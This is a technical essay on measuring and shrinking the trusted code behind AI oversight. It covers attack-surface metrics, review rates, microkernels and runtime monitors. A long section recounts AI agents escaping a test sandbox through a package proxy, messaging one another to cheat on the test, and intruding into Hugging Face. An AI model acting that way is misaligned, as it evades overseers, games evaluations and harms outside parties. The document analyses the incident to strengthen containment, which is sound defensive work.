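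Some interfaces combine standard system calls with other entry points. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Containers* (2025) examines software that runs ordinary programs inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated region that protects them from the machine's operator. Gramine exposes 169 system calls to the untrusted operating system. Mystikos exposes 179 standard calls and 24 of its own, while CoCo forwards 248 and adds five kinds of virtual device. The researchers' testing tool covered all of the standard calls but not Mystikos's additions, which have no standard specification to test against, so those 24 calls may deserve disproportionate attention.

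The permitted operations also differ in how dangerous they are. Andronchik and Lokhmakov listed 14 kernel features associated with past vulnerabilities and checked which ones code in each sandbox could reach. Code could reach five of them from gVisor, a Google sandbox that handles most system calls in an ordinary program instead of the host kernel. It could reach seven from a product built on Firecracker, even though Firecracker's filter permits fewer system calls (55, versus 84 for gVisor). The researchers caution that code that can reach a feature cannot necessarily exploit it.

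### Manadhata and Wing's attack surface metric

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, computer scientists who worked together at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a metric that gives some operations more weight than others. Let M be the set of methods through which data can enter or leave the system, C the set of channels by which outsiders can connect to it, and I the set of untrusted data items, such as files that an outsider can write and the system later reads. Each resource r gets the weight

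w(r) = damage potential of r ÷ effort needed to use r.

The system's measurement is then three totals:

(Σ w(m) over m in M, Σ w(c) over c in C, Σ w(d) over d in I).

The damage potential of a method depends on the privileges it runs with, that of a channel depends on its protocol, and that of a data item depends on its type. The effort depends on the access rights an attacker needs first. Suppose the company's analyst scores ordinary privileges as 3 and administrator privileges as 5. The analyst scores the effort as 1 if anything in the sandbox can call the method and 5 if only an administrator can. The proxy's method for reading requests runs with ordinary privileges and anything in the sandbox can call it, so its weight is 3 ÷ 1 = 3. The proxy's method for reloading the approved list runs with administrator privileges and only an administrator can call it, so its weight is 5 ÷ 5 = 1.

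The totals depend on these scores, and another analyst might reasonably choose different ones. If one system has a lower total for methods but a higher total for channels than another, the metric does not rank them. The metric also does not account for flaws, so a perfectly written method counts as much as a careless one with the same privileges and access rights.

Manadhata and Wing applied the metric to two mail servers and two file-transfer servers. To test whether they had chosen the right factors, they surveyed expert users and statistically analysed Microsoft's security bulletins. The results suggest that privileges and access rights matter to attackers, but they do not establish that halving a system's totals would halve its risk.

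*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) warns that reducing an attack surface does not necessarily improve security, and gives the example of uninstalling security software. This is a problem when measuring an oversight system, which consists of security software. Deleting its learned monitor and log collector would probably reduce the measured attack surface without making the system more secure.

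### Settings and suppliers

None of these measures counts the approved list or the people who can edit it. To measure privileged configuration, the company could count only the settings, rules and credentials for which some value would make its claim false. Ubuntu's kernel in the web-server experiment had 4,679 options switched on, but most had no bearing on any particular claim.

A single setting can matter more than hundreds of others. Docker, the most widely used container software, filters system calls by default. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona, a sandbox product built on Docker, starts its containers in a privileged mode that turns this filter off. An approved list whose only entry allows every address would also rank as smaller, by number of settings, than the company's list of three exact destinations. Counting settings is therefore most useful for producing an inventory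 that someone can check.

The number of separate parties is the number of organisations and projects whose mistakes or bad faith could make the claim false. This number can change even when the amount of code stays the same. Abdollahi and colleagues put the policy checks in a second virtual machine, which the processor protects from the host. This removes the host's operating system and the people who run it from the trusted base but adds the second virtual machine's kernel, so the base may hardly shrink in lines of code. But if a cloud company owns the host, the user no longer has to trust that company's administrators to enforce the policy.

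The number of parties depends on what counts as one party. Linux can count as one project or as thousands of contributors. According to daroc, Linux 6.19 contained about 53,000 more lines of Rust than the previous version, mostly from a library that the kernel's developers had copied from the wider Rust community. A company that counts Linux as a single supplier would not notice the library's authors.

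### Two designs for the coding agent

Most agent sandboxes combine isolation with control over network traffic. *Tracekit Box* (2026) lists several, including a tool from Anthropic that uses operating-system sandboxing and a proxy that filters by domain. The company in the running example could run its agent in a Docker container on a general-purpose Linux kernel and send the traffic through a general-purpose proxy, or it could run the agent in a Firecracker virtual machine and write a proxy that only enforces the approved list. Published figures allow a rough comparison of the two designs' isolation.

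| Measure | Container | Firecracker | Smaller | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel source needed for isolation | Linux's container features | Much the same features, plus 120,000 lines of KVM | Container | Agache and colleagues, 2020 |
| Source lines that face the agent | 2.4 million | 170,000 | Firecracker | Kurmus and colleagues, 2013; Agache and colleagues, 2020 |
| System calls permitted | 361 | 55 | Firecracker | Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026 |
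| Host-kernel lines executed | 90,595 | 77,392 | Firecracker | Anjali and colleagues, 2020 |
| Projects supplying the isolation | 4 | 2 | Firecracker | Project names from Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026 |

The container does better on the first measure because Firecracker does not replace the kernel's container features. Amazon's engineers run Firecracker in a sandbox made from many of those features, as a second layer of defence. Firecracker also needs KVM in the host kernel, which a company that uses only containers could leave out when compiling. Both designs need software outside the kernel as well, either Firecracker or Docker's own programs.

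The second row reverses the ranking, although its two figures were counted differently. The container figure covers only the functions an unprivileged program can reach in a 2012 kernel without a system-call filter. The Firecracker figure covers all of Firecracker and KVM, including Firecracker's tests. Docker's filter would reduce the container figure, but the kernel has also grown a lot since 2012. The container figure is about 14 times as large, so the ranking is probably right, but the ratio is not a reliable measure of the difference.

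The system-call figures are more recent and easier to compare. Docker's default filter, as of version 29.5.2, allows 361 calls unconditionally. The two numbers still describe different situations, because an agent in a container can make its calls as soon as it starts, while an agent in a Firecracker virtual machine would have to take over Firecracker before it could make any of the 55.

*SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple's macOS, argues that with small virtual machines the host's kernel is "not reachable". That is true of direct calls, but when the agent sends a packet or writes to its disk, the virtual machine monitor has to use the host kernel. Anjali and colleagues measured this indirect use on Linux and found that even with Firecracker, their tests executed 77,392 lines of host kernel code.

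Those tests covered processing, memory, networking and file writing. They executed the fewest lines of the host kernel, 63,163, when run without any isolation, so this measure would rank having no sandbox as the safest option. They executed the most, 91,161, under gVisor, although its filter allowed only 53 system calls. Isolation raises the count because it needs some kernel code to run, and the code it blocks was mostly code that the tests would not have used anyway. The number of executed lines is a poor guide to what the agent could reach, because an attacker may try things that normal programs don't.

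The four projects in the last row are Linux, Docker and two that Docker builds on, containerd and runc. The other design's two projects are Linux and Firecracker. The row counts projects, not people, and leaves out the makers of the hardware and compilers that both designs need.

The table has no row for the proxies because their sizes would depend on what the company built. A general-purpose proxy has code for many features that the company would switch off, so it would measure much larger in source lines than in reachable code. It would probably also need more settings. The company's own proxy might take a few hundred lines, but it would still need libraries to handle web requests and encryption, and those could be far larger than the proxy. If the company wrote its own, it would depend on one fewer outside party.

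### What nobody outside the manufacturer can count

Measurements of the trusted base can leave out code that isn't public. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) describes a method for checking computations on encrypted data with ordinary computer hardware, and gives the method's trusted base as 40,000 to 60,000 lines of code, depending on the application. This total excludes firmware that runs beneath the operating system, the chip's microcode (the internal instructions that carry out its more complex operations) and the code in a separate security chip. The paper says that none of this code is public and treats it as part of the hardware.

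Such omissions can distort comparisons. The same paper notes that Intel's SGX, another system for isolating sensitive code, does without some of the firmware and software that the paper's own design needs, but relies on a significant amount of microcode. A count of source lines would therefore make SGX's trusted base look smaller than it is. Moving a function from published software into a secret part of the chip lowers the count, even if the function is just as complicated.

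Some models' weights are public, and anyone who has a model's weights can count them. But a weight is not comparable to a line of code, because reading it does not reveal what it does. If the company ever makes a claim that depends on its learned monitor, it should list the model by name and version, separately from the lines of code. Firmware and microcode should be listed the same way, with their size marked as unknown, because leaving them out would amount to counting them as zero.

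### What a size claim should disclose

A published size is useful only if a reader could repeat the count or at least see what it covers. At a minimum, it should state:

- the security claim that the base supports, and which trusted components the total leaves out
- the version and build configuration of each component, and the date of the count
- the counting tool and its version, and how it treated blank lines, comments, tests, generated code and libraries
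- the compiler settings, if the size is in bytes or instructions
- for reachable code or permitted operations, where the attacker starts, which filters are on, and whether the number is what the system allows or what somebody observed
- the settings and outside parties that the claim depends on
- every component of unknown size, by name.

Reports of the trusted base's size should give a figure for each component as well as the total. *ISC-FLAT* (2023), which describes a way to check what small embedded devices have executed, does this well. It lists the lines and kilobytes for each of five modules, including an outside library, and names the counting tool, its version and the compiler setting. The text gives the total as 542 lines and the table gives it as 562, but the five entries add up to 544. The error is trivial, but readers can find it because the paper lists the size of each module.

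## Does a smaller trusted base make oversight easier to audit?

Anderson wanted the reference monitor to be small because he thought that people could analyse only a small program completely. His argument can be written out in steps:

1. The more code a trusted base contains, the more flaws it contains.
2. A reviewer can examine only so much code in an hour.
3. An auditor with a fixed budget can therefore examine all of a small base but only part of a large one, and a flaw in the unread part could make the security claim false.

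The argument also depends on reviewers finding most of the flaws in the code they read. It applies directly to code audits and indirectly to the record audits that rely on them.

### Do flaws grow with size?

*The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites two estimates of how many faults remain in finished code. One is 6 per thousand lines on average and 0.5 to 1 at best, and the other is 1 to 3. Even at 0.5 per thousand, the Linux kernel, which then had 26 million lines, would contain about 13,000 faults. If the company in the running example wrote its own proxy in 500 lines, the same estimates would give it 0.25 to 3 faults. Most of these faults would be unrelated to security. The estimates also differ by a factor of twelve, so they can show that an operating system has more faults than a short program, but not which of two proxies of similar length has more.

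Research on security flaws in particular supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, by Shin, Meneely and colleagues, studied the Firefox browser and a version of the Linux kernel. It took 28 measures of each source file, covering code complexity, code changes and developer activity. In both projects, 24 of the 28 distinguished files with known vulnerabilities from the rest. Models that combined all three kinds of measure identified over 80% of the vulnerable files, with fewer than 25% false positives.

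The models of Shin and colleagues would save an auditor less reading than the drop in file count suggests. Compared with choosing files at random, they would have cut the number of files to inspect by at least 71% but the number of lines by only about 28%. The files they flagged were evidently much longer than average, and the time an audit takes depends on the number of lines.

Once an auditor knows how long each component is, complexity measures may add little, because long programs tend to score as complex. Haldar's *Size is the best predictor of code quality* describes a study in which the correlation between such measures and bugs disappeared once the researchers controlled for total size. The study concerned bugs in general, however, and a file's history of changes might still be informative about security.

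The size of the trusted base is still a crude guide to security. Jain, Tsai and Porter (2017), in *A Clairvoyant Approach to Evaluating Software (In)Security*, call existing security measures, including this one, "noisy at best". They think it is hard to tell whether a change to a program has made future vulnerabilities less likely, unless the change deletes a great deal of code. The stripped-down kernel that Kurmus and colleagues built for a web server fits this view, since its recorded vulnerabilities fell by less than its lines of code did.

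### How much can a reviewer read?

Published inspection rates mostly fall between 90 and 500 lines an hour. The University of Washington's *Inspection rate*, a lecture slide on formal inspections, gives 125 statements an hour for each reviewer's preparation and 90 to 125 for the meeting that follows. CM Crossroads reports a larger study by a company that sells code-review software, which recommends reviewing fewer than 500 lines an hour, in batches of about 200 lines and at most 400.

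According to Conley, the vendor's study drew on 2,500 reviews but took its defect data from a random sample of 300, because the full database was not reliable enough. It also counted any change that resulted from a review as a defect. The limits it recommends are therefore reasonable advice for everyday programming, but a reviewer looking for a single path around a proxy would probably need to work more slowly.

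At 150 lines an hour, one person could read 10,000 lines in about 67 hours. Reading 30 million lines would take 200,000 hours, or 100 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. The table applies the same rate to some components the company might rely on.

| Code | Lines | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy that only enforces the approved list | 500 (assumed) | 3 hours |
| seL4, a very small kernel | 9,000 | 60 hours |
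| Firecracker and KVM | 170,000 | 7 months |
| Linux code within reach of an unprivileged program, 2012 | 2.4 million | 8 years |
| Linux 6.19, C code only | 19.2 million | 64 years |

These times are minimums because they cover one reading by one person. In a formal inspection, several people prepare separately and then meet. According to the University of Washington's slide, the full process takes up to 40 person-hours for 500 statements, or about 40 person-years for a million lines. At that rate, 10,000 lines would take 800 person-hours instead of 67.

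The code also changes while the auditor reads it. One person would need about nine weeks to read just the roughly 53,000 extra lines of Rust in Linux 6.19, and the kernel's developers produce the next version in about the same time.

Large programs can be inspected. *Experience with Inspection in Ultralarge-Scale Developments* (Russell, 1991) reports on the inspection of 2.5 million lines of code at Bell-Northern Research, a telecommunications laboratory, and concludes that inspection was still one of the most efficient ways to remove defects. But a large organisation can spread such work over many developers and several years, which an outside auditor with a month to assess an AI company's sandbox can't do.

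Reading code also doesn't reveal all its defects. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work as part of a disciplined process. Review speed affected how many defects were removed, even after they adjusted for the developers' ability. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects, so a careful reading may miss nearly half.

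This weakens the idea that an auditor can establish a program's correctness simply by reading all of it, but it is also another reason to prefer small programs, which she has time to read repeatedly. Suppose a program has one fault per thousand lines and each review finds half of the remaining faults. Four reviews of a 10,000-line program would take about 270 hours and reduce ten faults to an average of 0.6. Four reviews of a 30-million-line program would take 400 years of work and still leave almost 1,900 faults. Real reviewers do worse because they tend to overlook the same things.

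Code is even harder to audit when its author is hostile. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces computer scientist David Wagner's account of a test he ran with Ka-Ping Yee on Pvote, a voting machine program that Yee had designed to be easy to verify. Wagner and Yee planted a bug that the usual pre-election test would not catch, then told reviewers which 100 lines to search. They also gave the reviewers the design principles and a written argument for the program's security, and let them ask questions, but warned them to treat the answers as coming from adversaries. The company could arrange a similar review of its 500-line proxy, and should consider doing so if an AI model wrote the code. Nobody could give reviewers this much help with every part of an operating system.

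The company would still depend on its host kernel, however well it had reviewed its proxy. Anderson's argument gives its full benefit only if the whole trusted base is "small enough to analyse completely". If only the proxy is that small, the company can still move its reviewers' time to the components with the least evidence behind them.

### What a smaller kernel would have prevented

Biggs and colleagues tried to quantify the security benefit of a small trusted base by comparing Linux with a hypothetical operating system built on seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel does only the most basic jobs, such as keeping programs apart and passing messages between them. Device drivers, file storage and networking run as separate programs, each with only the privileges it needs. In Linux, all of these run inside the kernel, so a flaw in one driver can expose the whole machine.

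The three researchers took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that the public database rated critical as of late 2017. For each one, they asked what an attacker could have done on the hypothetical system to a security-critical application that needed networking, storage and a display. Two of them judged each vulnerability independently, and the third settled any disagreements. Three vulnerabilities had too little public information to judge, which left 112.

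| Judged effect of the microkernel design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The application would be unaffected | 33 | 29% |
| The application would be unaffected if the kernel had a formal proof of correctness | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker could only disable a service | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker could read or alter data through a service | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

The first two rows make up the 40% of vulnerabilities that the researchers judged a proven microkernel would have eliminated. Adding the next two rows gives their main result, that 96% would no longer have been critical.

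The study's weakness is that nobody built the system or attacked it. The researchers imagined its design and assumed the best case, in which the application's programmers had done everything they could to limit its dependence on other services. The judges also knew which answer favoured microkernels, and Heiser had helped to develop seL4. The paper does not report how often the two judges disagreed. The count includes only flaws in Linux, but a new operating system with all of Linux's functions would have flaws of its own.

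For an AI oversight system, the 40% figure is more useful than the 96%. The 96% includes 43 vulnerabilities that would still have let an attacker read or alter data through one service. If that service were the host's networking, the company's claim about destinations could be false even if the rest of the machine was safe. Biggs and colleagues measured how far the damage from a flaw would spread, not how easily an auditor would have found it, so their study supports small trusted bases but gives no direct evidence on auditing.

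### AI that finds vulnerabilities

How fast humans can inspect code may soon matter less, because AI models can now search it for vulnerabilities. Whether this strengthens the case for a small trusted base depends on whether attackers or reviewers benefit more.

The security researcher Dino Dai Zovi argued in 2026 that if AI makes vulnerabilities 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, code that a system exposes unnecessarily becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability, so defenders should prioritise shrinking their attack surfaces and trusted computing bases. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, which quotes him, takes the multiplier to mean that delay is riskier. Organisations used to tolerate oversized trusted bases because they expected to have years to clean them up, but they may now have months.

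Dai Zovi's argument is conditional, and its multiplier is an assumption that can't apply equally to every flaw. If attackers already had a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw, AI can make its discovery at most five times as likely. The full multiplier applies only to obscure flaws that nobody would otherwise have found. But rarely used code that a company has never got round to removing is a likely place for such flaws, so the argument is strongest for the excess code Dai Zovi has in mind.

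But defenders can use the same models. In Alice's interview *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI*, the former security chief expects a worrying flood of newly found vulnerabilities in the short term but thinks the long-term outcome could be good, because everyone is also running the models over their own code. If a model can read 30 million lines over a weekend, the second step of Anderson's argument no longer holds in its original form.

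After reading the code, somebody still has to confirm each finding, write a fix, test it and install it everywhere. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders only for defenders who can handle the findings and ship the fixes, and that everyone else mostly learns of the problem sooner. Censys' *You Can't Out-Patch AI. You Can Out-Reduce It* recommends reducing exposure instead of trying to patch faster. Censys sells products for managing exposure, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but more code does need more patching.

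Better searching also helps a small base more than a large one. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of finding each flaw that matters. Even one missed flaw may be enough for an attacker, so the relevant figure is the model's chance of finding them all. In a base with F such flaws, that chance is 0.9^F, which is 59% for five flaws and practically zero for 500. To match the smaller base, the model would need about a 99.9% chance of finding each of the 500 flaws.

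An auditor would also have to decide how much to trust a clean result, since a better model might have found a flaw that this one missed. Anderson saw the same weakness in break-in exercises. If the program is short, the auditor can check the result by reading the code.

One product provided some evidence for both sides in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment through a proxy, Artifactory, which is a software package repository made by the company JFrog. OpenAI (2026) then used its own models to find more vulnerabilities in Artifactory and reported them to JFrog. According to The Hacker News, JFrog released fixes, and at least three of the vulnerability records published that month credit OpenAI's researchers. The models were therefore useful for defence, but this search came after the escape. OpenAI also concluded that advanced models can find new ways into real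 systems without seeing the source code, so keeping a large program's code private would not protect it.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The escape began in a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox.

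The agents had no direct connection to the internet. So they could install the software packages they needed, OpenAI gave them access to an internal copy of Artifactory, which fetched packages from public sources for them. Some of OpenAI's other research workloads could reach the web through a controlled cache, but in these tests Artifactory was the only permitted path to the internet.

The trusted base for the claim that no agent could reach the internet therefore included all of Artifactory, even the functions that the agents didn't need. On 9 July, an agent that had already gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet, and OpenAI's other network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory, a general-purpose package proxy that had become the only remaining barrier.

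Artifactory also connected the agents to one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the product is not designed to isolate its users' activity from one another. Agents noticed traces of others at work and began to leave messages. In the main period of the incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 22% that no model had ever solved.

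OpenAI's tools and staff noticed signs of trouble four times, according to OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents posting messages and reaching the internet | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
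| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity linked to Artifactory's access rights | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

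The agents regained access to the internet just after midnight on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to the agents on 20 July, while investigating the alert from the day before.

OpenAI had tools to detect suspicious network and account activity in the research environment, which produced the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. It also had learned monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but had used them mainly on its internal coding agents, not on research workloads such as ExploitGym. OpenAI has since extended these monitors and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, although OpenAI made this assessment itself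 and already knew what to look for. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the responders already knew that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to move around the network.

Artifactory's size explains part of what happened. On 6 July, OpenAI brought the rebuilt Artifactory online, having removed the credential agents shared and blocked the functions they had exploited. Three early attempts to get out failed, but agents were on the internet again less than 47 hours after the relaunch. Over the next few days, they exploited further unknown flaws in other parts of the product. This is what we would expect from Anderson's argument that fixing the known flaws in a large trusted component gives little assurance about the rest. A proxy that only delivered packages from a fixed list would have had fewer functions to attack, and OpenAI's staff could have read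 all of its own code.

The evidence that size mattered is suggestive at best. OpenAI does not say how many lines of code Artifactory has, and nobody has tested the same agents against a smaller proxy. The failure of Anthropic's approved-list proxy also shows that a short program isn't necessarily secure. Configuration mattered too. The agents built their first message board with the credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages, without exploiting any flaw.

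The agents had so much time because warnings went unheeded. An internal team saw the agents on the internet about six weeks before 8 July, and on-call staff let the run continue eleven days before that date. If either warning had led OpenAI to halt the tests until it understood the problem, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened, regardless of how many flaws Artifactory had. OpenAI says that even after the July rebuild, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize that agents had been communicating with one another. A smaller trusted base would not have gotten this information to the people who needed it, although a narrower proxy might have made the agents' messages easier to notice.

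Late patching accounts for a different part of the damage, all of it inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents took control of a machine in OpenAI's research infrastructure by exploiting a publicly known flaw in its Linux kernel. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), a post by a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the Artifactory machine in early July without patching that flaw, which had been public for weeks. The Hugging Face intrusion had ended six days before the 19 July attack, and according to OpenAI the attacks on its own infrastructure did not contribute to it. An auditor could have found the missing patch without reading any source code, by comparing the installed kernel version with the list of known vulnerabilities.

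OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, so that a flaw in one product should no longer be enough to let an agent escape.

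## How can the trusted code be reduced without weakening the oversight?

OpenAI dealt with Artifactory partly by removing it. Few companies can do the same with a proxy or an operating system, because their agents need what these programs do. Companies can still reduce the amount of code they trust in four ways: leave out unused features, split a program so that only a small part holds its privileges, put a smaller kernel underneath, or let a large program propose actions that a small one checks.

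### Removing unused features

Kurmus and colleagues cut 85% of the lines from a web server's kernel with almost no loss of speed. The main danger of recording what a program uses and removing the rest is losing code that runs rarely but is still needed. If the disk never filled up during the recording, the engineer may remove the code that handles a full disk. If a proxy crashes because that code is missing, it forwards nothing, so the company's claim about destinations stays true. But if a log collector crashes while the proxy keeps running, it will lose entries.

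Engineers can also replace a general component with a simpler one. In *End-to-End Security of Information Flow in Web-Based Applications*, Singaravelu (2007) built a small program for paying in online shops. Singaravelu replaced the Mozilla browser's encryption library, which had over 180,000 lines, with an 8,600-line library written for small devices that offers only a minimal set of standard algorithms. A 200-line parser for simple tables replaced Mozilla's 19,000-line parser for web pages. This reduced compatibility, because shops had to send the shopping cart in the simplified format, which an unmodified web server could not do.

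### Splitting the program

Removing features leaves the remaining code with all its old privileges, although most programs need those privileges in only a few places. In Singaravelu's method for splitting a program, the engineer traces which components handle sensitive data, moves them into a separate program called an AppCore, and changes the original program to call the AppCore when it needs those components.

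In the shopping example, the customer fills the cart in an ordinary browser. At checkout, the shop's server contacts the AppCore, which displays the cart, takes the payment details and encrypts them before passing them to ordinary network software. That software can lose the message, but it can't read it or change it unnoticed, so it stays outside the trusted base for keeping the payment details secret.

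The AppCore had 10,000 lines, against 978,000 for Mozilla. A transaction took 43.5 milliseconds, 11% longer than the 39.1 milliseconds on ordinary Linux, although the AppCore's times varied by about 8% from run to run. *Reducing TCB complexity for security-sensitive applications* (2006), which first presented the shopping client along with two other programs, gives the slowdown as "a few percent". The shopping client's hundredfold reduction was the largest of the three. The same approach cut complexity by a factor of three in a gateway for private networks and by a factor of five in a program for signing email.

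The trusted base still includes much more than the AppCore. The AppCore runs on a small kernel with its own supporting services, about a hundred thousand lines in all. Singaravelu also counts the user as part of the base, because the user has to check a strip at the top of the screen before typing a card number. The strip shows whether the program in front is trusted.

Splitting the code achieves little if the small part still runs on a large, fully privileged operating system. *3 key considerations for your trusted compute base* describes a developer who boasted of reducing a project's trusted base to one tiny, carefully checked component. That component ran on a complete Linux distribution that nobody had any more reason to trust than before.

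McCune, Parno and colleagues (2008), in *Flicker*, found a way to run a small piece of code on an ordinary computer without trusting its operating system:

1. A program passes the sensitive code to a module in the Linux kernel, which saves the operating system's state and pauses it.
2. A special processor instruction stops other devices from reaching the code's memory, turns off interrupts and debugging, and sends the code to a security chip, which records a fingerprint of it.
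3. The processor runs the code and nothing else.
4. Flicker erases any secrets from memory and adds a closing value to the chip's record, so that later software can't pass off its own results as coming from the protected code.
5. The operating system resumes.

The Linux module stays outside the base because the fingerprint would reveal any change it made to the code. McCune and colleagues describe the mandatory trusted software as fewer than 250 lines, but most uses need more. For example, they modified a login server so that only protected code handles the user's password. This requires a secure channel to the user's computer, and the modules for that channel total 4,410 lines, not counting the login code. The processor, its supporting chips and the security chip must also be trusted. The software is still much smaller than Xen, a virtual machine monitor that then had almost 50,000 lines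 and also depended on a full operating system.

Flicker was slow on the hardware of 2008. The login server took 1.2 seconds to show the password prompt instead of 0.2, and almost another second to check the password, mostly because of the security chip. Flicker also stops the rest of the machine while protected code runs. McCune and colleagues expected hardware changes to make it far faster. But with delays like these, Flicker would suit a signing key that the company uses a few times an hour, not a proxy that handles every request.

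The operating system can also refuse to run the protected code, and Flicker is not designed to prevent this. How much this matters for oversight depends on what the company uses the code for. If the code only raises alarms, an attacker who controls the operating system can avoid them by never calling it. But if the code holds a key that the agent's request needs to succeed, refusing to run the code only blocks the request.

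### Isolating with a smaller kernel

Singaravelu's set-up runs L4, a microkernel like seL4, directly on the hardware. A modified Linux runs on top of L4 as a program without special privileges, and the AppCore runs beside Linux. An attacker who takes over Linux can reach the AppCore only by sending it messages.

This removes Linux, with its millions of lines of code, from the trusted computing base for the payment details and has little effect on speed. In Singaravelu's tests, a transaction took 39.1 milliseconds with the AppCore and 40.2 when both shop and customer ran on Linux above L4 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

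The company in the running example would benefit less. Suppose it ran its proxy beside Linux on a microkernel but let Linux control the network card. A hijacked Linux could send the proxy's traffic anywhere, which would falsify the claim that no request reaches an unapproved destination. Encryption would not help, because it does not control where requests go. The company could move the network driver into a separate compartment, which would then be part of the trusted computing base. Or it could make the weaker claim that only approved destinations can read the agent's requests. Encryption by the proxy would support that claim without any trust in Linux, provided that the agent's traffic does not pass through Linux before reaching the proxy.

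### Letting untrusted code propose

The fourth technique keeps the large program but moves the decision to a small, protected one. McCune and colleagues applied it to a certificate authority, a service that vouches for the identity of websites by signing certificates. The large, untrusted server passes requests to a small program protected by Flicker, which checks each request against the administrator's rules and signs only those that comply. An intruder on the server can request bad certificates, and may get some signed if the rules are weak, but cannot steal the signing key. Once the authority discovers the break-in, it can revoke individual certificates, which is much less disruptive than replacing its key. The delay is again about a second per signature, because the security chip took 0.9 seconds to release a key in the similar login system.

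This works only when an answer is easier to check than to find. Another of McCune and colleagues' test programs has volunteers' computers look for divisors of a large number. If a computer reports a divisor, the server can check it with one division. If it reports no divisors in its range, the server would have to repeat the whole search to check, so Flicker protects the search itself. The best-known example of an easy check is the proof checker, a small program that verifies each step of a proof found by a much larger program.

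Most oversight of AI agents follows this pattern, with the model as the untrusted proposer. For example, a coding agent proposes a network request, and the policy engine decides whether to allow it.

### A safe fallback for learned controllers

A moving machine cannot always stop as soon as a monitor detects a problem, so the monitor needs a safe alternative ready. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple one that engineers can analyse fully stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

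Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse vehicle towards a wall d metres away at speed v. The vehicle can accelerate at up to a, its brakes slow it at b, and the monitor checks it every T seconds. In the worst case, the network accelerates until the next check. The monitor can therefore leave the network in control only if

d > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the vehicle covers before the next check, and the last is the distance it needs to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a = 1, b = 2 and T = 0.1, the monitor has to switch at about 1.3 metres from the wall. Nobody has to understand the network to check this. The trusted base consists of the formula, the braking controller, the sensors, the brakes and the value of b. If a wet floor halves the braking, the monitor would have to switch at about 2.4 metres, so it will switch too late even though its code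 is correct.

A monitor can be generated automatically instead of written by hand. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), which concerns the small computers that run industrial machinery, cites a method that generates a monitor, called a shield, from a stated safety property. The generator then becomes part of the trusted computing base unless somebody checks the monitor it produces.

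For a software agent, the usual fallback is to refuse the action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FIDES, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy. When FIDES blocks a call, it notifies the model, which can then try something else. When attackers planted instructions in the data, the agent completed 64% of its office tasks with the checks on and 56% with them off. In the three other sets of tasks, the checks lowered the completion rate by 2 to 10 percentage points. Refusing can also be unsafe. An agent that has deleted the old copy of a database may do more harm by stopping than by continuing, so the company would need a fallback that restores the old copy.

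### The semantic gap

A small monitor may be correct and still receive too little information to judge an action. This problem is called the semantic gap, the difference between what a monitor observes and what the action means. For example, if a user lets an agent buy a coffee maker for at most $50, the monitor may not receive enough information to tell whether a purchase meets those terms.

| Where the check happens | What the monitor receives | What somebody has to tell it |
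|---|---|---|
| System call | A request to send encrypted bytes to an address | Which calls and addresses to allow, though this can't reveal the price |
| Web request | A message to the shop's ordering page | Which messages place orders and where to find the total |
| Tool call | A call such as "place order", with the item and price | What each tool does and where its data comes from |
| Generated program | The whole plan, from search to order | The same, plus the rules of the programming language |

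*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes finding the right level at which to write rules as an open research problem. Traditional systems have stable layers where designers can write meaningful rules, such as the boundary between a phone app and the phone's services. Agents often have no such layer between a request in plain English and the resulting action.

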